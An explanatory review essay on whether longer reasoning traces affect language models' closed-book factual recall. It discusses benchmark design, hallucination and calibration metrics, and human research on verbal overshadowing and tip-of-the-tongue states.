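# Does longer reasoning make language models less reliable at recalling facts?

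## The question and how it is measured

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" as an example of a short factual question with a single correct answer, Michio Sugeno. A question is closed-book when a language model has to answer it without a search engine or documents. The model can then use only its parametric knowledge, which is whatever training has stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

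Developers now train many language models, called reasoning models, to write a chain of thought before the final answer. This text is the reasoning trace, and an answer without one is a direct answer. A trace helps in mathematics because the model can build each line of working on the one before. It can't help in this way with the question of who won the IEEE's Rosenblatt Award in 2010, because nothing in the question allows the model to deduce the answer, Sugeno. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. Their standard example is a person's birthday, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays.

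Some factual questions require several steps. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give the example of asking which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. Answering it requires recalling two dates and matching them, so it is clear how reasoning could help. The dispute is mainly about single-hop questions, which require recalling only one fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, call the idea that reasoning could help with these "highly counterintuitive". Google's guide for developers lists fact retrieval among the easy tasks that do not require thinking, with "Where was DeepMind founded?" as its example.

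Still, longer reasoning could plausibly help or hurt recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model might fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model may never have stored the fact (an empty shelf), or it may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it from that wording (a lost key). Reasoning might help the model retrieve a stored fact by bringing up related material first. It cannot supply a fact the model never stored, but it can supply a plausible candidate, so a model that would have answered "I don't know" may give a wrong name instead. Psychologists have found a related hazard in people, called verbal overshadowing, in which describing something in words can impair later recognition of it.

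### Three comparisons that the debate runs together

"Does reasoning hurt recall?" can refer to at least three experiments, and a result from one does not answer the others.

**Reasoning off against reasoning on, in the same model.** Some hybrid models have a setting that makes them either write a trace or answer directly. Both modes use the same weights and therefore the same stored knowledge, so any difference in the answers must come from the mode. This is the cleanest way to learn whether having a trace helps or hurts, but Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model may work better in the mode that dominated its training, a confounder they call ON/OFF bias. Their control replaces the real trace with the filler sentence "Let me think.", written once in one condition and repeated to the length of the original trace in another. Both conditions run in reasoning mode, so a gap between them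 reflects the amount of computation and not the mode.

Researchers cannot run this comparison on many current models through the ordinary settings. OpenAI's guide states that GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request to set reasoning to "none". Google does not let users disable thinking on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warns that the "minimal" setting on other Gemini 3 models does not guarantee that thinking is off. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models determine for each request whether to reason, and might answer a simple factual question directly even with thinking enabled.

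Short/long studies compare shorter and longer reasoning traces from the same model. They vary test-time compute, the computation spent while answering, which in practice mostly means the number of reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This comparison measures how additional reasoning affects a model that already reasons, but not whether some reasoning is better than none. For example, suppose a model's accuracy rises over its first 300 reasoning tokens and falls over the next 3,000. An on/off study, which compares reasoning with no reasoning, would correctly report a benefit if its traces were short, and a short/long study would correctly report harm.

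Zhao and colleagues lengthened reasoning in three ways, depending on what each model allowed:

- A reasoning effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which OpenAI's models and some others accept.
- A thinking budget, which suggests a number of tokens.
- Budget forcing, for models whose weights are public: whenever the model is about to end its trace, the experimenter appends the word "Wait" and the model carries on.

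These methods are not interchangeable. An effort setting does not fix how long a model reasons. OpenAI notes that its models adapt within each level, using fewer tokens on simpler tasks, so "high" may change little on a question about a date. Anthropic explains that effort on Claude models affects every token in the response, including the visible answer, so a higher setting may change how the answer reads as well as how long the trace runs. Budget forcing does guarantee a longer trace, but it does so by pushing the model past the point where it would have stopped, and the result may not apply to a model that reasons at length unprompted. At a minimum, a study has to count the tokens the model actually wrote.

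**Models with reasoning training against models without it.** OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* compared o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Such a comparison is useful for choosing a product, but it is weak evidence about reasoning because two released models can also differ in size, training data and how readily they decline to answer, any of which can change the score. A better-controlled design takes two copies of one base model and gives reasoning training to only one. Unlike the other two comparisons, this design can detect whether the training changed the weights in ways that harm or improve recall, an effect that would appear even in direct answers.

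### Three meanings of "less reliable"

A model can answer a closed-book question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly. The hallucination rate, which Zhao and colleagues call the "hallucination ratio", is the share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains, that it answers wrongly. Accuracy alone doesn't show how the remaining questions divide between wrong answers and abstentions.

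An invented example shows how much this matters. A model answers 100 questions at low effort and the same 100 at high effort.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 31 |
| Wrong | 10 | 24 |
| Abstained | 60 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 31% |
| Hallucination rate | 10% | 24% |
| Precision (right answers among attempted ones) | 75% | 56% |

Accuracy has gone up by a point, and someone who looks only at accuracy will conclude that longer reasoning does no harm. But the hallucination rate has more than doubled. A user who receives an answer at low effort can expect it to be right three times in four; at high effort the odds are only a little better than even. The model attempted 15 more questions, and in total this brought one more right answer and 14 more wrong ones. (Dividing the errors by attempted answers instead of all questions would give 25% and 44%, so the denominator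 is worth checking in any source.)

Whether low or high effort is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses *p* points, low effort scores 30 − 10*p* and high effort scores 31 − 24*p*. High effort scores higher only if *p* is below 1/14, meaning that a wrong answer does less than a fourteenth as much harm as a right answer does good. At *p* = 1, low effort scores 20 and high effort scores 7.

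In practice, two models with almost the same accuracy can differ nearly threefold in wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Both are reasoning models, so the figures don't measure the effect of reasoning itself.

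Totals also don't show which questions the model got right. The 31 right answers at high effort may include all 30 from low effort, or the model may have gained eleven and lost ten. To find out, we have to compare the answers question by question.

The last meaning of "less reliable" is worse calibration. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%. When a perfectly calibrated model states 75% confidence, it is right three quarters of the time. If the model in the example states 75% for every answer at both settings, it is perfectly calibrated at low effort but overconfident by 19 points at high effort. Calibration can also worsen when the answers stay the same, if a longer trace raises the stated confidence. In later experiments, such gaps are summarised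 in a single number, the calibration error.

### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

Much of the evidence comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions that Wei and colleagues paid annotators to write. Each question had to have one indisputable answer, so an annotator would ask "which city" rather than "where". The answer also had to be unchanging over time, available by the end of 2023, and supported by a web page. A second annotator then answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers agreed. A third annotator answered a random 1,000 of the questions, and the researchers estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, mostly because of ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other.

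The questions also had to be hard. While writing each question, annotators saw four responses from OpenAI models, nearly all of them versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. The resulting set has fewer questions that models easily get right than an ordinary set would, so a new method has more room to raise accuracy than to lower it.

A language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged, so a response that names the right footballer but adds that another may also have scored is marked incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

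They summarise the three grades in an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision. With *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *n* not attempted, it equals 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*). In the invented example it falls from 43% to 40%, so it reflects some of the damage. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its expected score by guessing whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. The formula gives an even lower threshold, half the model's current F-score. The low-effort model would therefore raise its expected score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above about 21%, which is too lenient for anyone who has to rely on the answers.

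Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found further problems in the original set. It has 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for instance. Their revision, made at Google, cuts the 4,326 questions to 1,000:

1. Allowing only one question per source page leaves 3,095.
2. Removing near-duplicates, by meaning and then by shared words, leaves 2,664.
3. Dropping questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content leaves 1,855.
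4. Balancing topics and types of answer leaves 1,218.
5. Resolving or discarding cases where sources conflict leaves 1,073.
6. Discarding questions that the leading models all answered correctly leaves 1,000.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 also favoured difficult questions, so the set still leans towards questions that earlier models got wrong. Haas and colleagues' metadata marks 3.7% of the questions as requiring some reasoning and 7.3% as taking several steps. Gekhman and colleagues count 903 of the 1,000 questions with neither label, so the set is a fair test of plain recall.

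The revision also changed the grading. Numerical answers now have an explicit range, so for a count of 8,282 United Nations volunteers, any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted, whereas the original instructions counted it as incorrect. The same responses could therefore yield different hallucination rates under the two graders, and reasoning could plausibly make such lists more or less common.

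### What an instruction to abstain does to the scores

How often a model abstains depends partly on the model and just as much on the prompt. With default settings on SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9%. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer "only when you are sure of it" and otherwise to say "I don't know". With that instruction, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 30% of SimpleQA questions wrongly in its ordinary reasoning mode. Without it, the model's hallucination rate rose above 90%. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions when given the same instruction, so the researchers dropped it for those two models. Their hallucination rates therefore can't be compared with those of the other models, though each model's short and long traces can still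 be compared with each other.

Without an instruction to answer only when sure, a model attempts nearly every question, so the test mainly measures recall, and the hallucination rate is roughly 100% minus accuracy. With the instruction, the test measures both recall and the decision to answer. But "sure" has no fixed meaning. If a longer reasoning trace lowers the model's threshold for answering from 70% confidence to 40%, wrong answers will increase with no change in what the model can recall.

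Kalai and colleagues propose that the prompt tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and state the scoring rule. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a chance *q* of being right, the expected score from answering is *q* − (1 − *q*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. The penalty for an error is one point at *t* = 0.5 and nine points at *t* = 0.9. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading corresponds to *t* = 0, where a guess never scores worse than abstaining.

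## Human experiments on describing a face and then recognising it

Recalling something usually makes it easier to recall again. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, reported an exception. Their first experiment had four steps:

1. Participants watched a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery.
2. They worked on an unrelated filler task for 20 minutes.
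3. Half of them spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face. The other half, the control group, listed US states and their capitals.
4. Everyone looked at a line-up of eight photographs that included the robber, and either picked a face or answered that he was not there.

In the control group, 64% picked the robber, compared with 39% of those who had described him. In another experiment in the same paper, participants wrote the description straight after the video and then did a ten-minute filler task before the line-up. Correct picks fell from 71% without a description to 49% with one. The samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for this 22-point loss runs from under 1 point to 44 points.

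### The 2014 replication and the order of the tasks

By 2014 more than 600 publications had cited the finding, although Schooler had noted that later experiments produced smaller effects. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, measured the effect across 31 laboratories, which registered their plans in advance and used the original video and photographs. Their control groups listed countries and capitals, because many participants lived outside the United States. The protocol required at least 50 participants per condition in each laboratory, or about 3,100 people in total.

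The organisers had meant to copy the first experiment of 1990, but the protocol mistakenly put the description before the filler task instead of after it. One laboratory noticed, and before anyone had analysed the data the organisers decided to run a second experiment in the intended order. Twenty-two of the laboratories took part, with at least 30 participants per condition (about 1,300 people). The mistake turned out to be useful, because the two experiments differ in almost nothing except the order of the tasks.

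| | Description straight after the video | Description 20 minutes later, just before the line-up |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |
| Correct picks, control group | 55% | 54% |
| Correct picks after describing | 51% | 38% |
| Pooled difference (95% interval) | −4.0 points (−7.2 to −0.9) | −16.3 points (−20.5 to −12.1) |
| Difference in 1990 | −22 points | −25 points |

With the delayed description, every laboratory found a loss, ranging from 11 to 29 points. With the immediate description, estimates ran from an 18-point loss to a 14-point gain, and no single laboratory could distinguish its result from zero. Alogna and colleagues detected a small effect of the immediate description only by pooling the data, and simply counting significant results would have missed it.

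In the delayed order, participants wait 20 minutes before describing the robber and then see the line-up immediately. In the other order, they describe him immediately and wait before the line-up. Because both intervals change, the replication can't show which one matters. Few real witnesses are at risk if the harm requires a line-up straight after the description, since the police rarely work that fast, but most are at risk if it requires only a wait before the description.

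Some evidence suggests that the wait after the description matters. Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, review an experiment by Finger and Pezdek in which a pause between the description and the line-up reduced the harm to recognition. Finger later found the same benefit when participants listened to music or worked on a maze in between. Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, tested 509 children and adults with a 24-hour gap before the description, after it, or not at all. Describing the face cut correct picks from 63.9% to 39% overall, and the researchers found no link between delay and accuracy. But with four age groups, two tasks and three delays, each combination had only about 21 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect of timing.

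An earlier summary, *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001), also pointed to timing. It combined 29 comparisons with 2,018 participants and found a small average effect, equivalent to a correlation of −0.12. Describing the face was more likely to harm recognition when the line-up followed immediately and when the instructions pushed people to elaborate. Alogna and colleagues converted the average into a loss of about 12 percentage points, which falls between their own two results. They suspect this estimate is too high, because the older literature contains more significant findings than samples of around 70 people should produce. This suggests that studies without positive results went unpublished.

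### Why describing a face might do harm

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler's own explanation was that describing a face interferes with the visual memory of it. In their account, a participant who writes "long nose, dark eyes" later compares the photographs with those words, which are vaguer than the original memory and may be wrong. The best evidence for this comes from Meissner, Brigham and Kelley, who found the most harm among participants made to fill 25 lines with description, guessing if necessary, and less among those warned to write only what they were confident of.

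The visual memory of a face may survive the description. In *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997) cite another experiment from the 1990 paper, in which giving participants only a short time to choose a face reduced the harm. If people consult their visual memory before their verbal one, a quick choice relies mostly on the visual memory, which must still be there.

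Other results are hard to explain by what people wrote. In experiments that Chin and Schooler review, describing one face also impaired recognition of a different face, and describing a car impaired recognition of a face that nobody had described. Better descriptions also don't reliably go with better recognition. Dehon and colleagues found no link between the two, while Meissner, Sporer and Susa (2008), in *A theoretical and meta-analytic review of the relationship between verbal descriptions*, found a link that varied in strength with the type of experiment and the delays.

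Chin and Schooler suggest instead that describing a face changes how people look at the line-up. People recognise a face as a whole but describe it part by part, and they may still be attending to parts when the photographs appear. Macrae and Lewis produced a similar effect without any description. They showed participants the robbery video and then large letters made up of small ones, such as an S built from many Js. Participants who named the small letters were worse than controls at finding the robber, and those who named the large letters were better. A shift of this kind would explain why describing one face spoils memory for another, and why listening to music or doing a maze undoes the damage. Chin and Schooler concede, however, that hardly anyone had measured the shift itself.

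The evidence against the interference explanation may also be weaker than it looks. Hatano, Ueno and colleagues (2015), in *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, built a small neural network that learned to reconstruct simple drawn faces from blurred images and to label their eyes, noses and lips. It had no separate "whole" and "part" modes, yet labelling a face still made its internal representations less accurate. The network also reproduced the two findings that seem to count against interference: describing a different face harms recognition, and the quality of a description is not linked to recognition accuracy. So interference alone could produce the human results, though people may still do something else.

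The remaining explanation, proposed by Clare and Lewandowsky (2004) in *Verbalizing facial memory*, is that describing a face makes people more cautious about picking anyone, without damaging their memory. They may become cautious because they discover how little they can say about the face. A cautious witness more often answers "not present", which is wrong when the robber is in the line-up. When Clare and Lewandowsky removed that option, the effect disappeared. Chin and Schooler reply that two other teams found the effect even when witnesses had to choose someone, so caution can't fully explain it.

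### Line-ups without the culprit

The line-ups in the 1990 experiments and the 2014 replication always included the robber. The results therefore show how often people failed to pick him, but not how often they would have picked an innocent man if the robber had been absent. Mickes and Wixted (2015), in *On the Applied Implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"*, objected that without this second rate, nobody can tell whether describing the robber made people's memory worse or made them more cautious about picking anyone.

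*The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Eyewitness Memory* (Mickes, 2016) illustrates the problem using the replication's real rates of correct picks and invented rates of false picks. It measures memory with *d′*, which equals *z*(correct rate) − *z*(false rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means that witnesses are better at telling guilty faces from innocent ones, regardless of how willing they are to choose.

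| | Correct picks (real) | False picks (invented) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 54% | 2% | 2.15 |
| Description, if memory is worse | 38% | 6% | 1.26 |
| Description, if people are only more cautious | 38% | 0.7% | 2.15 |

The drop from 54% to 38% could mean that describers became more cautious or that they became worse at recognising the face. In the replication, among participants who answered wrongly, describers were less likely to have chosen another face and more likely to have answered "not present", by 12 percentage points in one experiment and 15 in the other, which suggests caution. But Mickes points out that when the description was delayed, the share of all participants who picked a wrong face was the same in both groups, which suggests that describers had become worse at finding the right one.

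Clare and Lewandowsky had already used line-ups with and without the culprit, and found that people who had described the culprit's face were more reluctant to pick anyone from either kind. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2017), in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, also tested people with and without the culprit present, but on a much larger scale. They used the original video and tested nearly 3,900 people online in four experiments. Two used line-ups of six photographs. The other two used "showups", in which the witness sees one photograph and decides whether it shows the culprit.

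| | Correct picks, control / described | False picks, control / described | Ability to tell guilty from innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up, immediate description | 49% / 52% | 11% / 9% | No significant difference |
| Line-up, delayed description | 62% / 38% | 9% / 7% | Worse after describing |
| Showup, immediate description | 65% / 57% | 29% / 18% | No significant difference |
| Showup, delayed description | 68% / 43% | 25% / 17% | Worse after describing |

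For the last column, Wilson and colleagues plotted correct picks against false picks at every level of confidence and compared the areas under the curves. False picks fell in all four experiments, so describing the face made people more cautious whether they did it early or late. Their memory was worse only when they described it late. In the previous section's terms, the describers abstained more, so wrong answers did not increase in any experiment, even though accuracy fell in three of the four.

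Wilson and colleagues suspected that late descriptions do more damage because people forget the distinctive details first. They found that late descriptions contained fewer useful words, such as "chin" and "jaw", but about as many generic ones, such as "white" and "male". They then gave single descriptions to 128 people who had not seen the video and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. Readers of immediate descriptions succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 3% for readers of late ones. This is only weak support for the explanation, because random guessing would succeed about 13% of the time and the difference was about nine people against two.

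Smith and Flowe (2015), in *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect*, also measured memory separately from caution, and found better memory in their control group than among people who gave an ordinary free description. But a later comparison of young and older adults, again with a 20-minute wait before the description, found fewer correct picks in both age groups and attributed the drop to caution rather than poorer memory. Researchers agree more about the drop in correct picks than about its cause.

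### Description and the link between confidence and accuracy

Witnesses can remember a face less well without becoming overconfident. In Wilson and colleagues' line-up experiment with the delayed description, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Of the 196 control participants who saw a line-up containing the robber, 44 picked him with a confidence of 6 or 7, compared with 32 of the 210 who had described him. When participants identified a suspect with that much confidence, they were right 95% of the time in the control group and 91% of the time after giving a description, a difference that was not significant. In the matching showup experiment, the figure was 87% for both groups.

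The kind of description people write may also matter. Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, analysed an experiment from 2012 and 2013 in which students saw two blocks of 14 faces. After each face, they spent 30 seconds either describing it or doing arithmetic. Some described features such as the eyes and nose, while others described traits, meaning how honest, attractive or friendly the person looked. Five minutes after the last face, the students had to recognise the faces among new ones.

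Describing helped in this experiment, with a *d′* of about 0.74 for students who had described one of the blocks and 0.41 for those who had only done arithmetic. This conflicts less with the robbery experiments than it seems to. The students wrote within seconds of seeing each face and had at least five minutes before the test, and other experiments with that timing find little harm or even a benefit. They also saw many faces and were not shown a line-up.

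Weatherford and colleagues then counted words in the descriptions. Descriptions with more features were associated with higher confidence, but not with significantly better memory of the block in which a face had appeared. Descriptions with more traits were associated with better memory of the block, but not with higher confidence. They conclude that a long list of features can inflate confidence without improving accuracy, which would mean that using more words worsened calibration.

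The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The correlation between features and confidence was only 0.12, and it reached significance because the analysis covered about 850 descriptions. The analysis of features and accuracy had about 70 data points. On one of the two tests, its coefficient was 0.19, which was larger than the one for confidence but not significant. Also, nobody assigned students to write more or fewer words, so those who remembered a face well may have had more to write about it.

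### Voices, tastes and memories that are already verbal

Researchers have found verbal overshadowing with voices, music and colours as well as faces. The experiments on taste are the most informative, because they compare people with different vocabularies. Melcher and Schooler had participants taste a wine, describe it or do something else, and then pick it out from other wines. Describing the wine impaired recognition only in regular drinkers without training, who could taste more than they could put into words. People who did not drink wine noticed too little for their descriptions to misrepresent, and trained experts had the words for what they noticed.

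Expertise had not been assigned in the earlier study, so Melcher and Schooler ran a follow-up using mushrooms. They trained some participants to tell mushrooms apart by eye and taught others concepts for classifying them. After this training, describing a mushroom mostly impaired recognition in the first group and improved it in the second.

Describing a face, a voice or a wine seems to impair recognition because each contains more than most people can put into words. Chin and Schooler therefore expect no interference when the original material is easy to verbalise. A name or a date is already verbal, so someone who remembers that Michio Sugeno won the Rosenblatt Award loses nothing by writing down the name, and has no impression of the whole to break into parts. Only the explanation based on caution would apply as readily to facts as to faces, since people can become more hesitant about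 any kind of answer.

The tasks also differ, because a line-up shows the right answer among wrong ones, while a closed-book question requires people to produce it themselves. The control groups in the robbery experiments did some recall of that kind when they spent five minutes listing capital cities, but the experimenters used it only to keep them busy.

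## Human experiments on explaining preferences and searching memory for facts

Schooler also studied whether putting things into words can distort a preference. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate brands of strawberry jam, and told some of them to analyse why they liked or disliked each one. Those students' ratings agreed less with expert ratings than the other students' ratings did.

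In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take the following semester. One group analysed its reasons, another rated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of reflection led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion, which in this study came from student evaluations of the courses. Wilson and Schooler suggest this happened because analysing reasons can draw attention to criteria that don't matter much, while rating every attribute can make the options look more alike than they are.

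Agreement with experts is an odd standard for judging preferences, because a student who prefers a different jam from the experts hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and instead measured whether people were still happy with their choice weeks later.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and, with the experimenter out of the room, picked one to keep. About 25 days later, a different experimenter phoned to ask whether they had hung the poster up, whether they planned to keep it and how much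 they liked it.

| | Control group | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Took home an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Rating of the poster they took, just before choosing (1 to 9) | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Satisfaction weeks later (0 is the average) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The women who gave reasons were happy with their posters at first, and the difference in satisfaction appeared only later. Wilson and colleagues think people give too much weight to the reasons that are easiest to state. On average, the women gave roughly two reasons for liking each humorous poster and one for disliking it, even though the humorous posters weren't popular with the control group. It is easier to say what is good about a funny caption than about a Monet. In this account, a woman adopts the opinion that her reasons imply, forgets the reasons over the next few weeks, and goes back to her usual taste.

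The evidence that giving reasons changed the women's opinions is fairly good, because the experimenters randomly assigned them to the two groups. The evidence about regret is weaker. If regret comes from switching to a humorous poster, the women who gave reasons but still took an art poster should have been as satisfied as the control group. Their satisfaction averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23 for control participants who took an art poster. The women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster were the least satisfied, at −0.45, but there were only six of them.

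Knowledge of art seemed to protect people from this effect. Giving reasons lowered the average rating of the art posters from 7.4 to 5.6 among women who had taken few art courses, but made little difference among those who had taken more (6.3 and 6.5). This comparison split only 35 women into four groups and was not statistically significant, but it resembles the wine experiments, in which describing a wine harmed only untrained drinkers. Wilson and colleagues also expect no harm with something like a can opener, since the reasons people can state for liking one are probably the real ones. They add that in several earlier studies, people who analysed their reasons were no less confident in their preferences than people who didn't, so people can't rely on their confidence to tell whether a preference has shifted.

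### Distraction and complicated choices

*On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, 2006) made the much broader claim that people choose better between complicated options if they stop thinking about them. Participants read about four fictional cars, each with either 4 or 12 attributes. The best car had 75% positive attributes and the worst had 25%. Participants then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams. Those who thought about the cars generally picked the best one when there were 4 attributes, but did poorly when there were 12. Those who solved anagrams did about equally well in both cases. Each of the four groups had only around 20 people.

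Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued that the effect occurs because conscious thought can handle only a few attributes at once and gives some of them too much weight. They saw no reason why the effect should be limited to shopping, and recommended leaving complex political and managerial decisions to unconscious thought as well. They also questioned 27 IKEA customers and found that those who had thought more about a purchase were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. But the customers were not assigned a length of time to think, so those with doubts about a purchase may have both thought about it longer and liked it less.

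Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested the claim that people choose better after distraction than after deliberation. They tested 399 students under the conditions that supporters of the claim had found most favourable. Each student read 48 statements about four cars or four apartments, then chose one either after deliberating or after three minutes of word-search puzzles. They then repeated the task with the other set of options and the other condition. The students picked the best option 61.9% of the time after the puzzles and 58.2% of the time after deliberating, a difference chance could easily produce. On the first choice alone, the figures were 55.2% and 55.6%. In six earlier experiments by supporters of the claim, the combined figures had been 62% after distraction and 31% after deliberation.

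Nieuwenstein and colleagues then analysed 61 comparisons, including their own. Forty-five showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. The significant results for distraction came from small studies. The average advantage of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, and it fell to 0.02 after a correction for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature. The correction assumes that the results of small studies scatter evenly around the true effect. That assumption may be wrong, but the result of the large experiment doesn't depend on it.

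So there is no reliable evidence that distraction improves complicated choices. The experiment doesn't support deliberation either, because students who deliberated chose no better than those who did a word puzzle. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that the students made up their minds while reading, then either remembered their decision or looked for evidence to support it.

These results provide little evidence about the poster experiment, because the students in the replication didn't have to explain their choices and the meta-analysis left out eight studies that had measured satisfaction weeks later. The evidence still supports the narrow finding that asking people for reasons can change what they prefer. It is less certain that their preferences become worse, partly because each way of defining "worse" has problems. Dijksterhuis and Nieuwenstein both defined the best car as the one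 with the most positive attributes. This counts good mileage the same as any other advantage, so a buyer who cares mainly about mileage could sensibly choose a "worse" car.

In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) looked instead at whether people's preferences were consistent, and found in five experiments that deliberation made them less so. Measuring consistency doesn't require an expert, but people can be consistent about a choice they will regret. Medical diagnoses do have right answers, but attempts to show that distraction improves them have also given inconsistent results, according to *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015).

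### Words on the tip of the tongue

Experiments on recalling facts and rare words avoid this problem and are the closest human counterpart to closed-book questions. Many of them study the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people feel that they know a word but can't produce it. In *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill brought on several hundred of these states by reading people the definitions of rare words. People in this state knew some of the missing word's letters, how many syllables it had and where the stress fell. The closer they were to recalling the word, the more accurate this information was. They could hardly have known these things about a word they had never learned, so the word was in their memory but they couldn't retrieve it.

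People often find a word on the tip of their tongue if they keep searching. In *Context Got Your Tongue?*, Francisco-Andres (2026) asked about 140 younger and older adults general-knowledge questions in three rounds. When participants had an answer on the tip of their tongue, they produced it 28% of the time when given an immediate second chance. Of the answers still missing after that, they produced 17% in the next round and 20% in the last. People recover more words over longer periods. Francisco-Andres cites a four-week diary study in which participants spontaneously recovered 46% to 61% of tip-of-the-tongue words, depending on age, though another study limited to proper names found only 10% to 23%.

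The success rate rose only slightly, from 17% to 20%, because participants lost some answers between the second and third rounds while finding new ones. In the third round, they found 79% of the missing answers they had found in the second and 10% of those they had not. Out of 100 missing answers, they would find roughly 17 in the second round. In the third, they would find about 13 of those again, miss the other 4, and find 8 new ones.

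Hints can help too, but only when the word is in memory. In an experiment by James and Burke that Francisco-Andres describes, participants who had failed to answer a question read words that shared sounds with the answer. This helped those who had the answer on the tip of their tongue, but not those who didn't know it. Francisco-Andres had hoped that changing the background picture on the screen would also help, by freeing people from whatever was blocking the word, but it made no difference.

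People are more likely to recognise the right answer to a question when it has been on the tip of their tongue. Cleary and colleagues, whose work Francisco-Andres also reviews, let people who couldn't answer a question ask for multiple-choice options, with a point gained for a right choice and a point lost for a wrong one. The participants successfully used the tip-of-the-tongue feeling to decide when to take the risk.

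But people who feel that a word is on the tip of their tongue often have the wrong word in mind. In *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat* (2019), 40 students read definitions. After each one, the experimenters revealed the answer and asked the students whether it was the word they had been thinking of. On the first day, students reported 604 tip-of-the-tongue states, and in 292 of these they had been thinking of something else. Even when they pressed the "Know" button, they had the wrong word in mind 26% of the time.

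### Searching for longer and getting stuck again

People tend to get stuck repeatedly on the same words. To test whether longer searching contributes to this, Warriner and Humphreys (2008), in *Learning to Fail*, waited until a participant had a word on the tip of their tongue, randomly gave them either 10 or 30 seconds to keep trying, and then told them the answer. Two days later, participants were almost twice as likely to get stuck again on the words they had spent 30 seconds on. Because the assignment was random, harder words can't explain the difference.

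Warriner and Humphreys propose that people learn the failure by practising it. Someone trying to remember "obsidian" may keep thinking of "oblong", and the longer they search, the stronger the link between the meaning and the wrong sounds becomes. The 2019 experiment offers some support. When students got stuck on the same word again a week later, the same information came to mind in 26% of cases, compared with 13% when they had answered "Don't Know" both times. Similar-sounding words in particular came back more often.

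*Tip-of-the-tongue states reoccur because of implicit learning, but resolving them helps* (D'Angelo and Humphreys, 2015) reports six experiments in which people who had got stuck on a word could get stuck on it again a week later, but were less likely to if they had eventually found it themselves. Finding it with the help of a few letters worked about as well. The length of an unsuccessful search mattered only if people were really trying to retrieve the word. Humphreys advised readers of the BPS Research Digest to look the word up or ask someone, and otherwise to "stop trying, you are just digging yourself in deeper".

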